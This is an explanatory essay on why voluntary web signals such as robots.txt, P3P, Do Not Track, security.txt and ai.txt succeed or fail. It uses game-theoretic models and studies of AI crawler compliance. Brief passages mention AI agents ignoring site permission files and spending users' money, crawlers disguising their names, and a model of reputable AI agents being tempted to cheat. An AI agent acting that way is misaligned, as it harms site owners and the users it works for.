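# Why voluntary machine-readable web signals succeed or fail, and what it means for agent safety

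## What are these signals, and what counts as success?

Voluntary web signals are short, machine-readable notices in a standard format. No technical barrier forces anyone to obey them. The best known is robots.txt, a text file listing the parts of a website that its owner wants automated programs to leave alone. Another, P3P, let websites describe their privacy practices to browsers. Do Not Track let people tell websites, through their browsers, that they did not want to be followed around the web. Organisations use security.txt to publish an address for reports of security holes, and ai.txt is a name for several proposed files about what AI systems may do with a site's content. In each case, the sender publishes the signal, and the receiver's software reads it and may or may not act on it.

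### How a signal travels

Programs on the web exchange messages using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). A client sends an HTTP request for a page, and a server, the program that answers for the website, sends back a response, which normally contains the page. A browser sends a request when a person clicks a link. A crawler sends many requests automatically, following the links it finds, to collect pages for a search index or for AI training data. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the specification of the protocol, calls both programs "user agents", a term that also covers household appliances and light bulbs. A user agent can make a request with no person present.

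The message can carry header fields, which are named lines of extra information. A simplified one from a browser looks like this:

```
GET /news HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
User-Agent: ExampleBrowser/1.0
DNT: 1
```

The first two lines identify the page and the site. The third holds the user-agent string, the name a program sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy this string, so a crawler can pass as a browser or as another company's crawler. The last line is a Do Not Track signal. The server can return the same page whether or not its software reads that line.

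A header accompanies each message, but a file at a fixed address is more convenient for information about a whole site. Any site that has a robots.txt file keeps it at the same address, so a crawler that needs the rules for example.com fetches example.com/robots.txt. *Well-Known Uniform Resource Identifiers (URIs)* (Nottingham, 2019) explains that some programs need such information before they fetch anything else, and that attaching it to every page seems slow or laborious. However, each fixed address takes a name that the site's owner might have wanted, and two standards could pick the same one. The document therefore reserves a single folder, /.well-known/, for these files. The security.txt file belongs there, while robots.txt, which is older than the folder, stays at the top level of the site.

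### What W3C and the IETF can compel

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the specifications for robots.txt, P3P, Do Not Track and security.txt. W3C is an industry consortium of member organisations, while the IETF treats individual engineers, not their employers, as its participants. Neither can make anyone use what it publishes. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something for those who want to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate its use or "police its usage". W3C (2012) stated that it "has no enforcement power". It trains developers, supplies test suites and corrects errors in its specifications, but its current vision statement still leaves the success of its standards to voluntary adoption.

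IETF specifications often use capitalised words such as MUST to mark what a program has to do to conform. This wording can mislead newcomers, because nobody can penalise a company for violating a MUST, as *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) points out. Nottingham says successful standards more or less enforce themselves, since anyone who wants a website has to write pages that browsers can read. A regulator can add to the pressure by accepting conformity as evidence that a company has met a legal duty. For every success on the scale of HTTP, he counts hundreds of specifications that never caught on.

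Voluntary signals mostly lack that self-enforcement. A website with garbled HTTP loses its visitors, but a crawler whose maker ignores robots.txt still works and may collect more pages. Publication by W3C or the IETF is evidence that competent people reviewed a format, but evidence of its influence has to come from what Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, calls implementation, deployment and use.

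### The five signals

| Signal | Year | Sender | Receiver | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 1994; IETF standard in 2022 | Website owner | Crawlers | Which parts of the site a crawler may fetch | Request |
| P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences) | 2002, W3C Recommendation | Website owner | Browsers | What the site does with personal data | Self-description |
| Do Not Track | W3C work from 2011; final note in 2019 | Browser, on its user's instruction | Websites, and other companies whose content they embed | The user prefers not to be tracked | Request |
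| security.txt | 2022, IETF informational document | Organisation that runs the site | Security researchers and their tools | Where and how to report a vulnerability | Self-description |
| ai.txt | 2023 to 2025, separate proposals | Website owner | AI crawlers and other AI systems | What AI systems may do with the site's content | Request |

The last row covers more than one design. The company Spawning released ai.txt in 2023. In *Considerations for AI Opt-Out*, Nottingham (2024) suggested a file of the same name in the /.well-known/ folder, to let site owners refuse all AI crawlers at once without naming each one or shutting out search engines. Li and colleagues proposed a third version in 2025. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as a small rule language that lets owners allow or forbid actions such as training, indexing and summarising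 for particular paths or parts of a page.

### Requests and self-descriptions

With a request, the sender asks the receiver to do something or to refrain from it, and the signal fails when receivers ignore it. With a self-description, the sender states facts about itself, and the signal fails when the statement is false, empty or out of date. (The HTTP request described above is only a message between programs and has nothing to do with this distinction.)

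Take robots.txt as the example of a request. A site's owner might publish these lines:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-Agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The owner is asking ExampleBot to stay away and every other crawler to keep out of the drafts folder. A crawler looks for the group of lines under its own name and uses the group under the asterisk only if it finds none. If no rule matches, or the site has no such file, the crawler may fetch anything. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, specify all this in detail, including how long a crawler should rely on a saved copy of the file (normally 24 hours at most). But they describe the rules as ones "that crawlers are requested to honor", and add that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Owners who need to keep programs out should use real access controls such as a login, because a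 path listed in robots.txt is visible to anyone who opens the file, including people whose crawlers ignore the rules.

P3P, the example of a self-description, worked the other way round. A site's owner answered what W3C (2002) called a standardized set of multiple-choice questions about how the site handled personal information. The browser fetched the answers and compared them with its user's preferences. Cranor (2002), who chaired the P3P working group, explained that the browser could then block cookies, the small pieces of data by which a site recognises a returning visitor, on sites whose policies the user would not accept. P3P did not ask the site to change its behaviour. The browser's maker had little reason to ignore the answers, but the browser could not check them against what happened to data on the site's own servers.

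A single standard can contain both a request and a self-description. The Do Not Track header is a request, and Fielding and Singer (2019), in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, warn that sending it "does not imply that all recipients will comply". They also specify a reply in which the website describes its own tracking. Their text "does not define requirements on what a recipient needs to do", so even a willing recipient had to look elsewhere to find out how to comply. A site can instead name a separate set of rules that it claims to follow.

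### Four measures of success

A signal's success can be measured in four ways. Adoption is the share of possible senders that publish the signal. Compliance is the share of receivers, or of their actions, that follow a request. For signals that describe the sender, the equivalent of compliance is truthfulness, the share of published statements that are accurate and current. Effect is the change in the harm the signal was meant to reduce, compared with what would have happened without the signal.

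It is easy to offer evidence for one of these as if it were evidence for another. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reports that all the major browsers had implemented the header, but this doesn't show how many websites stopped tracking people. It also doesn't show how many users turned the header on, since Fielding and Singer require browsers to leave the setting off until a person chooses it.

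An invented example shows how far the measures can come apart. Suppose there are 1,000 websites and 50 crawlers, and each crawler visits each site once a month, which makes 50,000 visits. None of the owners wants these visits. Nine hundred of them publish a signal asking crawlers to stay away, so adoption is 90%. The makers of five crawlers obey it, so compliance is 10%. The signal then prevents 900 × 5 = 4,500 visits a month:

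share of visits prevented = adoption × compliance = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Nine in ten owners have published the signal, but 91% of the unwanted visits still take place. Each owner who asked for no visits gets 45 instead of 50.

A signal that few sites publish can still work very well for those sites. If the two figures were swapped, so that only 100 sites published the signal and 45 of the 50 crawlers obeyed it, the signal would again prevent 4,500 visits in total, but each of those 100 owners would see visits fall from 50 to 5.

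The multiplication rests on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that all receivers make the same number of visits. If the five obedient crawlers in the first case made 80% of all visits, compliance would still be 10% counted by crawler, but 80% counted by visit, and the signal would prevent 72% of the traffic. The second is that preventing a visit prevents a harm. Many AI models use crawl data gathered by third parties, according to *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), an account of a 2024 meeting on how websites can opt out of AI use. A company's own crawler could therefore obey every robots.txt file while the company trained its models on pages that someone else's crawler had fetched.

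A self-description succeeds only if it is true and somebody reads it and acts on it. In *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, Foudil and Shafranovich require every security.txt file to include a contact and an expiry date. They recommend setting the expiry date less than a year ahead so that old details do not linger, and adding a digital signature to guard against an intruder replacing the file with a false one. An organisation can do all of this correctly and still never read the reports it receives. Success should therefore be measured by how many security holes get reported and repaired because the file exists.

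A self-description may sometimes change the sender's behavior before any receiver reads it. Jules Polonetsky, chief privacy officer of the advertising company DoubleClick, argued in a testimonial for P3P that having to declare "I keep your data forever" had prodded many businesses into deleting old data. He was not a neutral source, since DoubleClick was a member of the P3P working group, but the mechanism is plausible.

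People confuse these measures partly because adoption is much easier to count. Anyone can fetch one file from each of a million sites. Measuring compliance requires server records and a way to tell who really sent each HTTP request. Checking truthfulness requires information from inside the sender's organisation, and estimating effect requires a comparison with a web that lacks the signal. Participants in the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe complained above all that they could not monitor compliance with their preferences. Some also doubted that stating preferences is sufficient in all cases without a way to enforce them or at least audit adherence.

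AI agents are systems that take actions, such as browsing, filling in forms or calling tools, to complete a task. They raise the question again because the old signals cannot describe these actions. In an example from Marro and colleagues, a site might let a travel assistant check seats but not pay for a booking without human approval, a rule that robots.txt cannot express. New signals can express it, but an agent that ignores one may spend its user's money, whereas a crawler that ignores robots.txt only copies a page.

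## When does anyone gain by obeying a signal that nobody enforces?

A company can collect more pages by ignoring robots.txt, and no standards body can penalise it. Obeying may still benefit the company if it will want something from the site's owner again. Economists call an arrangement sustained by this motive a self-enforcing agreement. Telser (1980) states in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* that each party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of the gains from continuing.

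### Repeated dealings

Whether a receiver gains by obeying a request depends on three numbers. The first, b, is the one-off gain from ignoring the request. The second, v, is the receiver's benefit per period from good relations with the sender. The third, the discount factor d, is today's value of one unit of benefit a period from now, and lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for a patient receiver who expects the relationship to last, and lower for one who needs money now or may soon be out of business.

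Suppose that a sender whose request goes unheeded breaks off relations for good. The receiver gains b at once and loses v in every later period. In today's terms the loss is

d·v + d²·v + d³·v + … = d·v/(1 − d)

so obeying pays when

b < d·v/(1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that b = 10 and d = 0.9, so d/(1 − d) = 9. If good relations are worth v = 2 per period, the receiver would gain 10 by ignoring the request but lose 18, so it obeys. If they are worth v = 1, it would lose only 9, so it ignores the request. The receiver's choice changes at about v = 1.11. Patience also matters, because with v = 2 but d = 0.8, the loss is only 8 and the receiver again ignores the request.

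In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) derive the same condition for promises inside and between firms, using an interest rate r, where 1/r equals d/(1 − d). They also let the temptation, b, change over time. A receiver with v = 2 and d = 0.9 obeys for years while b is 10, then stops once b passes 18, even though the sender has changed nothing. A page that was useful mainly for a search index can become valuable as training data, which raises b without changing v.

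When the temptation to ignore requests is too great for full cooperation, the parties can sometimes sustain partial cooperation, in which the receiver honours requests that require little of it and ignores those that require a lot. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which bots were less likely to comply with stricter directives.

A small site has little v to withhold, but a crawler's maker also gains little by ignoring its signal. The condition depends on the ratio of the two, so a site's size matters less than v alone would suggest. Owners of small sites are still worse off, because they rarely study their server records and so rarely notice when a crawler ignores their signals.

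To allow for this, let p be the probability that the sender detects a violation, and let L be a penalty that the receiver then pays on top of the lost relationship. Obeying pays when

b < p·(L + d·v/(1 − d))

With b = 10, v = 2, d = 0.9 and no penalty, certain detection gives 18 on the right-hand side, but a 50% chance gives 9, and the receiver ignores the request. A penalty of 5 raises the figure to 11.5 and restores obedience. If the sender catches only one violation in ten, the penalty has to exceed 82. (The same condition holds for a receiver who plans to ignore the request in every period until someone notices, with b as the gain per period.)

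False accusations weaken the deterrent further. An owner may blame a company whose crawler never visited, because another program used that crawler's name. If owners punish innocent receivers with probability q, obeying reduces the chance of punishment by only p − q, which replaces p in the formula. The relationship is also worth less to a receiver that may be punished even when it obeys.

A penalty usually requires an outsider such as a court. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* calls this external enforcement, and observes that almost all contracts combine it with self-enforcement. For purely voluntary signals, L is close to zero, but self-enforcement can still work. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that the threat of losing repeat purchases may be the cheapest way to make sellers keep their promises,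 since warranties and lawsuits cost money. Some computer networks create a penalty without a court. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) models one in which participants put down a deposit. If the noisy evidence suggests that a participant shirked, the protocol takes part of the deposit and moves the participant to a lower tier, which imposes L and the loss of v at the same time.

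### When lying pays

A similar comparison applies to self-descriptions. Let g be the sender's gain from getting others to believe a false statement, and let L now be everything the sender loses if the lie is exposed. Lying benefits the sender when g is greater than p·L, where p is the chance of exposure. If g = 10 and L = 100, the sender lies when the chance of exposure is 5%, because the expected loss is 5, but tells the truth when the chance is 20%, because the expected loss is 20.

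Many statements on the web carry no such risk. Economists call a claim cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it can sometimes make sense to believe such a claim, because a listener who believes a falsehood may do something that is bad for the speaker too. In their example, a company has two jobs it could offer Sally, who knows her own ability while the company does not. Each cell below gives Sally's payoff first and the company's second.

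| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally tells the truth here because a lie would put her in the wrong job. Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better and the company can't easily monitor performance, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it instead of 0. She will then claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company has to ignore her claim. If it thinks the two abilities are equally likely, it expects 1.5 from giving her the undemanding job and 0.5 from giving her the demanding one, so it gives her the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally is worse off, getting 0 instead of 2 even though she told the truth.

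An organisation has a reason to keep the contact address in its security.txt file accurate, because a wrong address mostly hurts the organisation itself. A website's owner has less reason to publish an accurate privacy statement, because the owner wants browsers to accept the site's cookies whether or not its practices are good. P3P, a format for machine-readable privacy statements, had this problem, and better syntax could not fix it.

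Between these extremes, a vague claim can be credible when an exact one would not be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be somewhat too high. If the sender could name any number, the receiver would discount it, the sender would inflate it further, and the number would become meaningless. But if the receiver recognises only a few broad categories, moving up a whole category may be a bigger exaggeration than the sender wants, in which case the sender picks the right one. The further apart the two parties' interests are, the coarser the categories have to be. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talk benefits neither party more than meaningless messages would.

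### Signals that cost something

Where interests conflict, a sender can convey information by doing something that a different type of sender would find too burdensome. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked this out for education. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, but the employer sees only how much education each has. Getting an amount y of education takes y in money and effort for a less productive worker and y/2 for a more productive one. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers get no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers get y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2.

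At y* = 1.5, for instance, a worker who doesn't study gets 1. Studying would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, so only the more productive one studies. Education makes nobody more productive in this example. It informs the employer only because it costs less productive workers twice as much. If it cost both groups y/2, everyone would study and the employer would learn nothing.

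Signalling can also leave the people who do it worse off. Without it, the employer would pay everyone the average. If less productive workers made up under three-quarters of the total, that average would be above 1.25, and even the more productive workers would be better off.

Honest and dishonest senders can both publish a text file at almost no cost, so the file alone cannot separate them. An outside audit might, if senders with bad practices have to spend more to pass it. In *terms.txt*, a proposal for a file of access terms addressed to crawlers and AI agents, Chowdhury (2026) points out that a digital signature proves who made a declaration and that nobody altered it, but not that it is true. A signature does make it easier to trace a false declaration to its sender, which raises p.

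Spence wrote about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. For them, the cost of the signal substitutes for a reputation. New websites and newly released AI agents are in a similar position.

### Coordination and conflict

Some signals only have to solve a coordination problem, in which both sides want a common rule and don't much mind which. Farrell and Rabin's example is two people who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants. One says which restaurant she will go to, and the other goes there. The statement is credible because the speaker wants it to be believed only if it is true, and because, once the other person believes it, the speaker gains by going there too.

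They contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two partners each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Low effort therefore gives a partner one unit more whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard doesn't change either partner's best choice. If the partners instead face the same choice every month, and any slacking ends the hard work for good, the earlier condition applies with b = 8 − 7 = 1 and v = 7 − 6 = 1. High effort is then the better choice as long as d is above 0.5.

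A single format can serve both kinds of problem. An owner who uses robots.txt to keep crawlers out of a calendar that generates endless empty pages also helps the crawlers' makers, and the two sides only need to agree on where the message goes and its syntax. When an owner puts the same two lines of text in front of news articles that an AI company wants for training, their interests conflict. A richer vocabulary would let the owner refuse more precisely, but it would give the company no new reason to accept the refusal. Marro and colleagues concede that the permission manifests they propose "cannot align incentives on their own", though they do help parties whose interests already agree.

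Interests often align only partly, as when two companies both want a shared standard but each prefers its own. Farrell (1987) found that talk helps players coordinate in such games, but even a small amount of conflict keeps talk from achieving complete coordination.

### The evil bit

The limiting case is a joke that the IETF published on 1 April 2003 as number 3514 in its series of Requests for Comments (RFCs). Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header, and the header had one unused bit. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) proposed that harmless packets carry a 0 there and packets with "evil intent" a 1. Attack programs MUST set the bit. Firewalls MUST drop every incoming packet that has it set, and MUST NOT drop any that doesn't. In the section on security, Bellovin warns that firewalls will not be able to do their jobs if faulty components fail to set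 the bit.

The format is hard to fault because it is unambiguous, takes up a single bit and needs no negotiation. A message that day on NANOG (2003), a mailing list for network operators, announced support for the bit in FreeBSD, a free operating system. But an attacker who sets the bit gives up the whole value of the attack and gets nothing in return. In the terms used above, b is large and v, p and L are all zero, so no value of d makes obedience worthwhile. According to Wikipedia's *Evil bit*, the name has come to stand for technical fixes that depend on the cooperation of the people they are meant to stop.

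Real signals can become more like this case over time. When a site's owner uses robots.txt to ask one crawler by name to stay away, the crawler's maker has a reason to make it report a different name.

### What makes protocols succeed

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218; Thaler and Aboba, 2008) compares eight case studies, including the web protocol HTTP, the remote-login protocol SSH and the early Wi-Fi encryption scheme WEP. It counts a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and people deployed it widely. Early success depended most on meeting a real need, with benefits that outweighed the drawbacks, and on giving early adopters something to gain even while the rest of the internet did without the protocol.

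Technical quality mattered little at that stage. WEP had serious flaws but spread anyway, because it offered some security when there was no alternative, and each network's owner could switch it on alone. Multicast between networks, which sends one stream to many receivers without duplicating it, was in many respects efficient. It failed because every router along the path had to support it, while the main benefit went to application makers. Thaler and Aboba conclude that protocols succeed most easily when the people who have to do the work also gain from it.

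Requests don't fit this pattern well, because the owner who publishes one hopes to gain from it, while the receiver has to change its conduct and often loses by doing so. Thaler and Aboba's evidence also explains adoption better than compliance. They picked a small sample of cases and judged them in hindsight, and most of those protocols, unlike robots.txt, are largely self-enforcing.

### What the calculation leaves out

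The formulas treat each sender and receiver as an isolated, calculating pair, but in practice other people are watching. A company caught by one site may lose the goodwill of many sites, along with customers and future staff, and v should include all of this. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second listener can make what a speaker tells the first either more or less credible. Browsers, journalists and regulators all read privacy statements on the open web, and a site willing to mislead a browser may hesitate to mislead a regulator.

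Reputation can also make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets for AI agents in which clients entrust more business to agents with better reputations, so those agents have more to gain by cheating. The model tracks both how good a reputation is and how much public evidence supports it, because a high score based on a few transactions may not attract the same demand as one based on a long record.

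The people who write crawlers and publish statements have their own norms. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and in one bargaining experiment they cite, people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum. Marro and colleagues expect large operators to have internal policies against deliberately getting round published rules, but they haven't measured this, and such a policy may not last once it becomes expensive.

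Gibbons and Henderson criticise their own model for assuming that the parties know which actions count as cooperation and which as defection, an assumption they call potentially heroic when a relationship is new. An engineer may misread a rule or never learn that the file exists. The site owner sees only the unwanted visit and can't tell whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

Website owners often send a signal without deciding to. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, collected opt-outs from AI training on 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites, and matched the sites' files to their hosting platforms' templates. Between 0.70% and 3.82% of the sites opted out, depending on the country. Vendors' default settings accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Opt-outs appeared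 on 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites when they were on by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on.

Defaults may be just as powerful among receivers. Marro and colleagues suggest that the makers of popular agent software build in a check for permission files, so that a developer who wants to ignore them has to turn the check off. People who never weighed b against v would then comply. A default on the sender's side can weaken the signal, though. Lawenda notes, from research on earlier privacy signals, that a signal's effect depends on whether recipients accept it as the user's own choice, and a receiver who would rather not obey can argue that a vendor's setting isn't the user's choice.

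## Why was robots.txt followed for decades, and do AI crawlers follow it now?

Robots.txt is the oldest of the five signals and was for a long time the most successful. Search engine companies had a lot to lose by ignoring it and little to gain. AI companies have different incentives, and studies of whether their crawlers follow it have found mixed results.

### A rule that crawler makers helped to write

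In 1993 and 1994, some crawlers, then usually called robots, swamped websites with rapid requests. Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, proposed robots.txt as a remedy in February 1994 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*). He and the other members of a robots mailing list agreed on a text on 30 June 1994. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994) describes it as a consensus that included most robot authors, and states that it is "not enforced by anybody".

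Three days later, Koster (1994) told a wider mailing list in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used the file or would soon support it. So robots' authors had promised to comply before most site owners had heard of the file. Koster recommended using it to keep robots out of large archives, temporary information and programs that generate huge trees of addresses, which robots' authors seldom wanted anyway.

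The rule stayed informal for decades. Koster (1996) wrote it up as an IETF draft, *A Method for Web Robots Control*, but the draft was due to expire in June 1997 and never became a standard. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) reports that developers had since interpreted the protocol somewhat differently. That July, Google and Koster submitted a new draft. According to Google, about half a billion websites relied on the file by then. The IETF published the result as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

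### How a crawler reads the file

The example in the first section had one rule for each crawler. Files with overlapping rules need a way to settle conflicts:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2026/
```

ExampleBot may fetch /archive/2026/may.html because both rules in its group match the page and the Allow rule, which has the longer path, takes precedence. It may not fetch /archive/2019/may.html, which matches only the Disallow rule. It may fetch everything in /drafts/, because a crawler that has its own group ignores the group under the asterisk. To keep ExampleBot out of the drafts, the owner has to repeat the /drafts/ rule in ExampleBot's group. If an Allow and a Disallow rule of equal length both match, the Allow rule applies. Inside a path, an asterisk stands for any sequence of characters and a dollar sign marks the end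 of the address, so "Disallow: /*.pdf$" covers every PDF file.

In RFC 9309, Koster and colleagues kept the 1994 rules and added a formal grammar and instructions for handling errors and saved copies. If the server answers a request for robots.txt with an error code in the 400s, such as "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server answers with a code in the 500s, meaning it has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the failure lasts for a long period, such as 30 days, the crawler may act as if there were no file.

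If a firewall answers a crawler's request for robots.txt with "forbidden", a status code in the 400s, the standard permits the crawler to fetch every page, which may surprise the site's owner. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) got such a response from seven of the 600 company websites they sampled, and suspected that firewalls were the cause.

Site owners also make mistakes when writing robots.txt files. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, collected 582,281 of these files in April 2024 and found 42,930 that name at least one crawler connected with AI language models. Of those, 74 used "Disallow: *" where the standard requires "Disallow: /". Common software reads the faulty line as permission to fetch everything, so weather.com allowed OpenAI's crawler when it meant to block it. At mashable.com, someone inserted rules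 for AI crawlers into the middle of an older list, so a line that allows certain pages accidentally applied to Google's AI token.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the software used in one earlier study had misread about 10% of robots.txt files. The software's developers have since corrected it.

### Why search engines obeyed

Google says search engines adopted the file to help owners manage their servers. The engines also had a commercial reason. Nielsen (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, quotes an article from The Verge saying that owners let search engines copy their pages and the engines promised to send people back to them. Both sides expected to need each other for years. An engine that ignored an owner's wishes risked losing the site's pages, which would have made its results worse, and an owner who shut out a popular engine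 would have lost visitors.

Search engines had little reason to ignore robots.txt, because many of the pages that owners closed off were duplicates, temporary files or endless calendars. Violations were also fairly easy to detect, since a handful of engines did most of the crawling that owners cared about, and did it under their own names. Sun and colleagues examined about 7,500 websites in the 2000s and found that owners gave the crawlers of popular engines more access, in line with each engine's market share (recounted in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026). A large engine that ignored robots.txt therefore risked losing this extra access.

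This explanation applies to companies that wanted a lasting relationship with websites, but not to programs that collected email addresses for spam, which had no such reason to obey. There is also little evidence of how crawlers behaved in those years, because researchers mostly counted robots.txt files and seldom tested whether crawlers obeyed them. The belief that everybody obeyed rests largely on search engines' own public commitments.

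Even those commitments had exceptions. Rijo notes that Google's crawlers for checking advertisements ignore the rules for all crawlers, which are marked with an asterisk, and obey only rules that name them. A page that its owner has closed to Google's search crawler can still appear in search results if other sites link to it, because robots.txt controls fetching but not listing.

### How AI training changed the exchange

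A company that trains a language model wants many of the same pages as a search engine, but its model may answer people's questions without sending them to the site. According to The Verge, this feels to many people like "all take and no give". Training raises b, the gain from ignoring a request. It also lowers v, the value of good relations, because the site owner and the AI company have less to offer each other.

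Search has moved in the same direction. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 people in the United States in March 2025 and found that they clicked on fewer search results when an AI summary appeared above them. Chowdhury, who cites these data, considers it a weakness that Pew worked out who had seen a summary by rerunning the searches later.

In 2023, OpenAI and Google each published a name that site owners could block in robots.txt. OpenAI published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, on 7 August. On 28 September, Google introduced Google-Extended, which owners can block to ask Google not to use their pages for some of its AI models. No crawler uses that name, and Google's search crawler continues to visit sites that block it.

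Site owners reacted quickly when a company had documented its crawler's name. Among several hundred popular sites that Cui and colleagues tracked, those that added GPTBot to their robots.txt files took a median of 27 days. The median for anthropic-ai, a name Anthropic had not documented, was 209 days.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains. They measured how much of the text in three major training collections came from sites whose robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers, counting it in tokens, the word fragments AI developers use to measure text. In April 2023, almost none of the tokens came from such sites. A year later, about 5% did, and more than 25% among the most actively maintained sources. Chowdhury reports that Longpre and colleagues also warned that site owners cannot use robots.txt to separate commercial training crawlers from those that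 serve archives or researchers, so owners who try to block the first often block the others too.

Later counts vary widely, mainly because they cover different kinds of site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared news sites that a rating organisation considers reliable with sites it considers sources of misinformation. Zyte, which published *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), sells web scraping. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, sampled young software and finance companies.

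| Date | Sites | What the owners bar | Share of sites | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Top million | GPTBot, from the whole site | 10.6% | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* |
| August–September 2025 | Top thousand | GPTBot, from the whole site | 25.2% | *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* |
| May 2025 | Reputable news | At least one AI crawler, from the whole site | Nearly 60% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
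| May 2025 | Misinformation | At least one AI crawler, from the whole site | Under 10% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| 2026 | 11,100 popular landing pages | At least one AI crawler, by name | 12.7% | Zyte |
| October 2026 | 569 start-ups | At least one AI training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |

The figure for reputable news sites had been 23% in September 2023. Start-ups have little reason to refuse anyone because their sites exist to attract attention, whereas newspapers depend on the content that AI companies want.

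I would be cautious about drawing a trend line through these numbers for the very largest sites.

Rijo reports that 35.7% of the top thousand sites barred GPTBot in August 2024, but Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that slightly under 21% had any rule for it in July 2025. Different lists of top sites may explain the gap. Zyte reports that 27.2% of the pages in its sample bar all bots, while Liu and colleagues found such a ban on fewer than 2% of consistently popular sites up to late 2024. This difference is so large that it probably reflects different definitions and samples more than a change in what sites allow.

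Some site owners seem to have used a ban to bargain with AI companies. Of the 40,455 popular sites that Liu and colleagues followed, 484 removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, and many of these belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot, including shops, perhaps to attract customers, and popular misinformation sites, perhaps to influence the output of AI models.

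Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers who blocked them through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land (2026).

### Refusing crawlers one name at a time

Site owners who want to refuse AI training have to know which crawlers to name in robots.txt. Cui and colleagues found 98 websites whose written terms forbid AI training. Only 43 of them barred GPTBot from the whole site, 18 gave every AI crawler full access, and none barred all 13 training-related crawlers on the researchers' list.

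Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of the web, causes particular confusion. It supplies many AI developers with training data, so a site owner who wants to keep pages out of AI training also has to block its crawler, CCBot. Cui and colleagues counted 1,583 domains with directly opposite rules for GPTBot and CCBot. The academic publisher Elsevier blocked GPTBot from its site but gave CCBot full access. FineWeb, a public training collection built from Common Crawl's data, contains 197,151 pages from sites whose terms forbid AI training. CCBot may have collected these pages without violating robots.txt, since many of the sites' owners had never put the refusal there.

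### Kim and colleagues: compliance falls as rules get stricter

Kim and colleagues, in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied whether crawlers obey the rules that site owners write. They used one institution's server records, which covered 36 websites and 130 bots that gave a recognisable name in their user-agent strings. On one of the sites, they replaced the robots.txt file with successively stricter versions and watched how the bots responded.

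| Rule in the file | Average compliance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Pause between requests (crawl delay) | 0.618 |
| Fetch only a limited part of the site | 0.314 |
| Stay away from the whole site | 0.261 |

This is the partial cooperation described in the previous section. A bot's operator loses only some time by obeying a pause, but gets none of the content if the bot obeys a full ban.

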